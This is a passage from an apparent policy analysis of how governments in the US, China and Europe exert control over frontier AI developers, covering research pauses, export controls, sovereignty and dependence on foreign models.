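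OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast released on 6 December that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But the joint statement OpenAI had signed the day before cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument against slowing legitimate research. OpenAI may accept the state's authority over the findings but dislike how the NSA has used that authority.

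### Whether slowing the research helps

Goldwasser, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, wrote *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) in Fortune. She favours careful disclosure but thinks slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She also thinks nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

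The companies' experience supports her. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses within months of each other, though they may not have found the same ones. If two developers could do this in 2026, a Chinese one might soon do it too. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A two-month halt would use up about two thirds of such a lead. This holds only if the general gap between models also applies to cryptography and Chinese developers are working on the problem, and neither is certain.

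The NSA has a better historical case than Soghoian allows. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, until outsiders published it. Secrecy can last for years when few people understand a subject, and even a much shorter delay would be useful now. A bank that needs until the summer of 2027 to replace its encryption is safer if nobody publishes an attack before then. But AI has greatly increased the number of people who could rediscover a result, so another delay of 16 years is unlikely.

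This argument supports keeping an attack secret much more than it supports halting research. A bank can replace a weak cipher without knowing how the attack works, but it needs to know that the replacement is sound, which requires people to keep trying to break it. The July attack on HAWK weakened a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. If a similar flaw exists in the standards that organizations are now rushing to adopt, a pause in research would postpone its discovery until much of the internet depends on them.

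A "first look" is also more controversial because the NSA's other job is reading foreign messages. The agency could exploit a new vulnerability before letting anyone fix it. There is no sign that it did so this time, and its early public warning is some evidence that it didn't. The proposed rules would still let the NSA decide in private whether to do so.

### Developers who ask for oversight

While the companies dealt with these private requests, several of their leaders and many of their employees were asking for more government power. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

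Dario Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs. The government could block a dangerous training run. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

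OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal framework argues that democratic processes should settle the main choices about frontier AI, and that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise to judge some of the risks. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. For example, an auditor cannot certify a model until there are agreed standards for it to meet.

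David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, often by keeping competitors out.

If developer A is two months ahead of developer B, and A alone waits 75 days before using its new model for research, B overtakes it. In February, Anthropic had used similar reasoning to justify dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. If a law makes both companies wait, A can be careful without being overtaken. But the law also preserves A's lead by holding B back, which Sacks objects to.

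How convincing the charge of capture is could depend largely on how the law is drafted. If the wait applied only to models much stronger than any that existed before, B could catch up to A's level while A waited, and the law would burden the leader most. If B had to wait at every stage that A had already passed, the charge would be much more convincing. Large companies could also afford permanent evaluators more easily than a new competitor could, even if the law exempted everyone below the frontier.

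A company exercises autonomy when it asks for a law that people around the President oppose, and it gives up some autonomy if Congress passes the law. The exchange can be sensible, because a developer that wants to move carefully could then keep a safety policy that competition would otherwise force it to abandon.

As with a golden share, officials could use the new power as leverage in an unrelated dispute, such as the one over Anthropic's military limits. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court would make this harder, though a determined administration could still cause expensive delays.

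Officials could still restrict developers if such a law were rejected. They stopped two Anthropic models in June without a published standard, and they appear to have stopped much of three companies' cryptography research with a request. A developer that objected to either action could not cite an agreed limit on what officials may ask.

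## AI developers and the state in China and Europe

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials discussed whether to let foreigners use China's best AI models. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, described a month of meetings between the Ministry of Commerce and the developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The report appeared about a week after the US Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.

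### What Chinese law requires

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and assist state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends, since the law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights. But a company that thought a demand went too far would have no independent court to hear its objection. Yahoo was able to argue its secret US case before a judge in 2008, though it lost.

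China also reviews AI models before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard sets the tests, which require a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them about politics, and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Chinese developers can read the standard they have to meet, whereas the White House has not published the framework that American developers face.

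The Chinese state also holds small stakes with special rights, similar to golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and could name one of its three directors. A similar purchase at an Alibaba subsidiary followed in 2023. Both subsidiaries were tied to media services, so officials probably wanted influence over content more than over AI research.

The state has less financial power over these companies. MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China, found that chipmakers receive the most state support, while model developers get less direct help. Alibaba sells mostly to private customers and does not depend on government orders the way Lockheed does.

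### Confirmed measures and press reports

The Chinese government prevailed over Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore. After Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale, relying on rules about foreign investment, technology exports and data. According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a blog, the agency reasoned that Manus had developed its core technology in China and had not finished separating from its Chinese affiliates. Chinese founders therefore cannot count on escaping the government's terms by registering their companies abroad.

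On 15 September 2026 the Chinese government also published travel rules that allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, AFP in The New Indian Express, 2026). The rules cover people who break technology export regulations as well (Pandey, *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, 2026).

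Accounts of how Chinese officials treat AI researchers come only from unnamed sources. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that China has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since the start of the year. By late September, the spouses and children of some executives reportedly also needed permission, even for short trips. If this is accurate, an executive thinking of defying the government has to consider the consequences for their family as well as the company.

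China has publicly announced new export controls on AI, though much of the plan is still a draft. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of exports that are banned or need a licence. Models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need an export licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

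The ministry explained how it would treat each way of supplying a model abroad in MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

| How a foreigner gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence where the risk is controllable |
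| On a customer's servers abroad | Licence needed |

The controls would not cover technology that is already public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone who has downloaded it could keep using it, but Moonshot would need an automatic licence before publishing the weights of a successor that size.

The Chinese and American governments have taken almost opposite approaches to controlling AI exports. The US order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using models on Anthropic's servers, whereas the Chinese draft leaves such access unrestricted and focuses on copies that leave the country. The Chinese approach is closer to the ordinary meaning of an export, and it protects Chinese companies' foreign sales.

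One part, set out in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), has been in force since 16 October. It requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of the listed technologies abroad, license them for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of the technologies' owner. Six days later, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

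The draft is much milder than the limits Reuters described in July, which could have covered open as well as closed models. ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that officials had discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who could fund start-ups. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, so they may have talked officials out of the stricter options, or those options may never have had much support.

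An automatic licence places little burden on a developer as long as officials approve every release. But it would give the government a procedure for refusing releases later. The government has a reason to want that power, because nobody can recall published weights and the ministry cites the danger of AI that writes malicious software.

### What a Chinese developer can refuse

A Chinese developer can probably adopt any safety policy that restricts its users more than it restricts the state. It can train a model to refuse more requests, test it for dangerous abilities or delay its release. Officials who worry about AI-assisted hacking have little reason to object to these measures. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that resembled those of Western developers.

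The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, forbade military use. A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. There is no evidence that officials asked for the change, and many developers choose that licence because programmers like it. In October 2025 Reuters found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek did not publicly object, and it could not have stopped the army from using the models because it had already published the weights.

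China has had no public dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. This may mean that Chinese developers agree with their government, settle disagreements in private or do not dare to object. An earlier case from another industry shows why they might be cautious. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, although China's internet regulator had reportedly suggested that it wait. Within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The next year Didi left the New York exchange, and the regulator fined it about $1.2 billion.

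Chinese companies may influence a policy while officials are still writing it, but publicly defying one looks far more dangerous for them than it was for Anthropic, which sued the US government and won one of its two main cases.

### Mistral and the value of being French

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, matters to European governments largely because it is not American. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which all 50 top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China. A French ministry would have little reason to choose Mistral over the leading American developers on capability alone, but Mistral's models are useful as a fallback in case the ministry loses access to American ones.

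The French state has supported Mistral in several ways. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is a shareholder. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding EU rules for general-purpose models such as Mistral's. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

Mistral has also taken on defence work. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, to develop AI for military systems. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls.

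Mistral's limits on use are modest. It released its first model, and many later ones, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows any use, including military use. It has a usage policy for its own services but has not publicized any limit comparable to Anthropic's two. France therefore had no obvious limit to ask it to lift.

If Mistral and the French government did fall out, Mistral would have some leverage, because France has no other domestic developer of similar standing. But a dispute would damage the reputation for reliability that helps Mistral sell to European governments. The French government might also block a sale of the company to an American buyer. French law lets it block foreign purchases in sensitive technologies, and in 2020 it stopped an American company from buying Photonis, a maker of night-vision components. Unlike Manus, Mistral could challenge such a decision in an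 independent court.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no AI developer comparable to Mistral, let alone Anthropic. *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes the danger these countries face. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") or watch the traffic that passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The paper's examples include SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

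Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI, where the hubs are a few companies' models and the cloud services that run them. A hospital in Lyon that uses an American model to check its software depends on the US government as well as the company, though it has a contract only with the company. The order of June 2026 showed the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is also possible, because the hospital's prompts pass through the developer's servers and American officials might demand them from the developer.

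The June shutdown alarmed allied politicians. Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Jordan Bardella, the French far-right leader, urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that allied governments relying on American frontier AI had no meaningful recourse if the U.S. government withdrew it.

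In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes the idea that export law was used as a weapon against Europe. He argues that officials wanted the models withdrawn from everyone and used export law, which treats foreigners and Americans differently, because no other power was as quick to use. Emergency economic powers, for example, require a threat that comes largely from abroad. He adds that a European regulator with credible evidence of the same flaw would also have come under pressure to act.

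Christakis is probably right about the motive, though his argument fits the first two weeks best. On 26 June officials let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again while others waited, so access then depended on whom Washington trusted. The motive also matters little to a hospital that has lost its software, as Christakis accepts when he calls the dependence real.

### Galileo and the cost of a substitute

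Europe has built a substitute for an American service before. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the signal in a crisis. The European Union approved its own satellite system, Galileo, in 2002 over American objections, because it wanted jobs and technology as well as independence. Galileo began offering services more than 14 years later, in December 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that allies will pay to duplicate a service because they never fully believe an assurance of access.

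Galileo also created a new dependence. Britain had helped pay for the system but lost access to its encrypted signal for governments and armed forces when it left the EU. It considered building its own satellites but dropped the plan in 2020.

Europe would find it harder to match the AI frontier than to match GPS, because the frontier keeps advancing. Once Galileo matched GPS, it stayed useful for years. The cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a frontier model would be about 14 times as expensive to train at the end of a three-year project as at the start. If better methods keep halving the computing needed to match a given model every eight months, matching today's models would take about 1/23 as much computing after those three years. Europe could therefore afford to match today's best model fairly soon, but the leaders would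 have better ones by then.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. But the computers a country needs to run open-weight models for its government and essential services cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries buy this capacity, store the weights locally, and use two suppliers from different countries where possible.

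How well such a fallback works depends on the task. Kimi K3 is capable enough for much ordinary work. But when British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. That difference would matter to a defender trying to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Moonshot also recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips.

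Companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds, data centres and models. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare these offers to the oil concessions through which American and British companies controlled resources in the Middle East. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because the oil companies were extracting a resource, while the AI companies are selling products. But a state that buys a "sovereign" data centre that uses American chips and software can still depend on American export decisions. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a closer AI partnership.

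### When foreign customers leave

Foreign customers who look for substitutes may protect themselves but reduce the developer's autonomy. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, half of it abroad, and $2 billion comes from its own government. If foreign customers withdraw $15 billion of business, the government's share of revenue rises from 5% to 8%, and the home market's share rises from 50% to 80%. A threat like Hegseth's to exclude the company from contracts at home then puts a much larger share of its business at risk.

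Foreign revenue protects a company only partly, because export controls cut that revenue. A government may still hesitate to block a popular product, since doing so costs the country sales and angers allies. Woodward and Rogoyski expect foreign income to discourage export-control orders for this reason, though it did not prevent the one in June. Foreign governments can also help a company, as the US government helped Apple against Britain. Fewer governments have a reason to support a developer with few customers abroad.

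American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, which pushes them towards domestic suppliers in the industry that the Chinese state supports most heavily. According to an analysis in Lawfare, tighter controls deepen this dependence and give the companies more reason to follow Beijing's priorities.

There is little sign yet that American developers are losing customers on this scale. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing in the quarter after the shutdown, though that figure does not separate foreign from domestic sales. Governments may also take years to change suppliers, as they did with GPS. Many will keep an American model for demanding work and move routine tasks to one they can run themselves.
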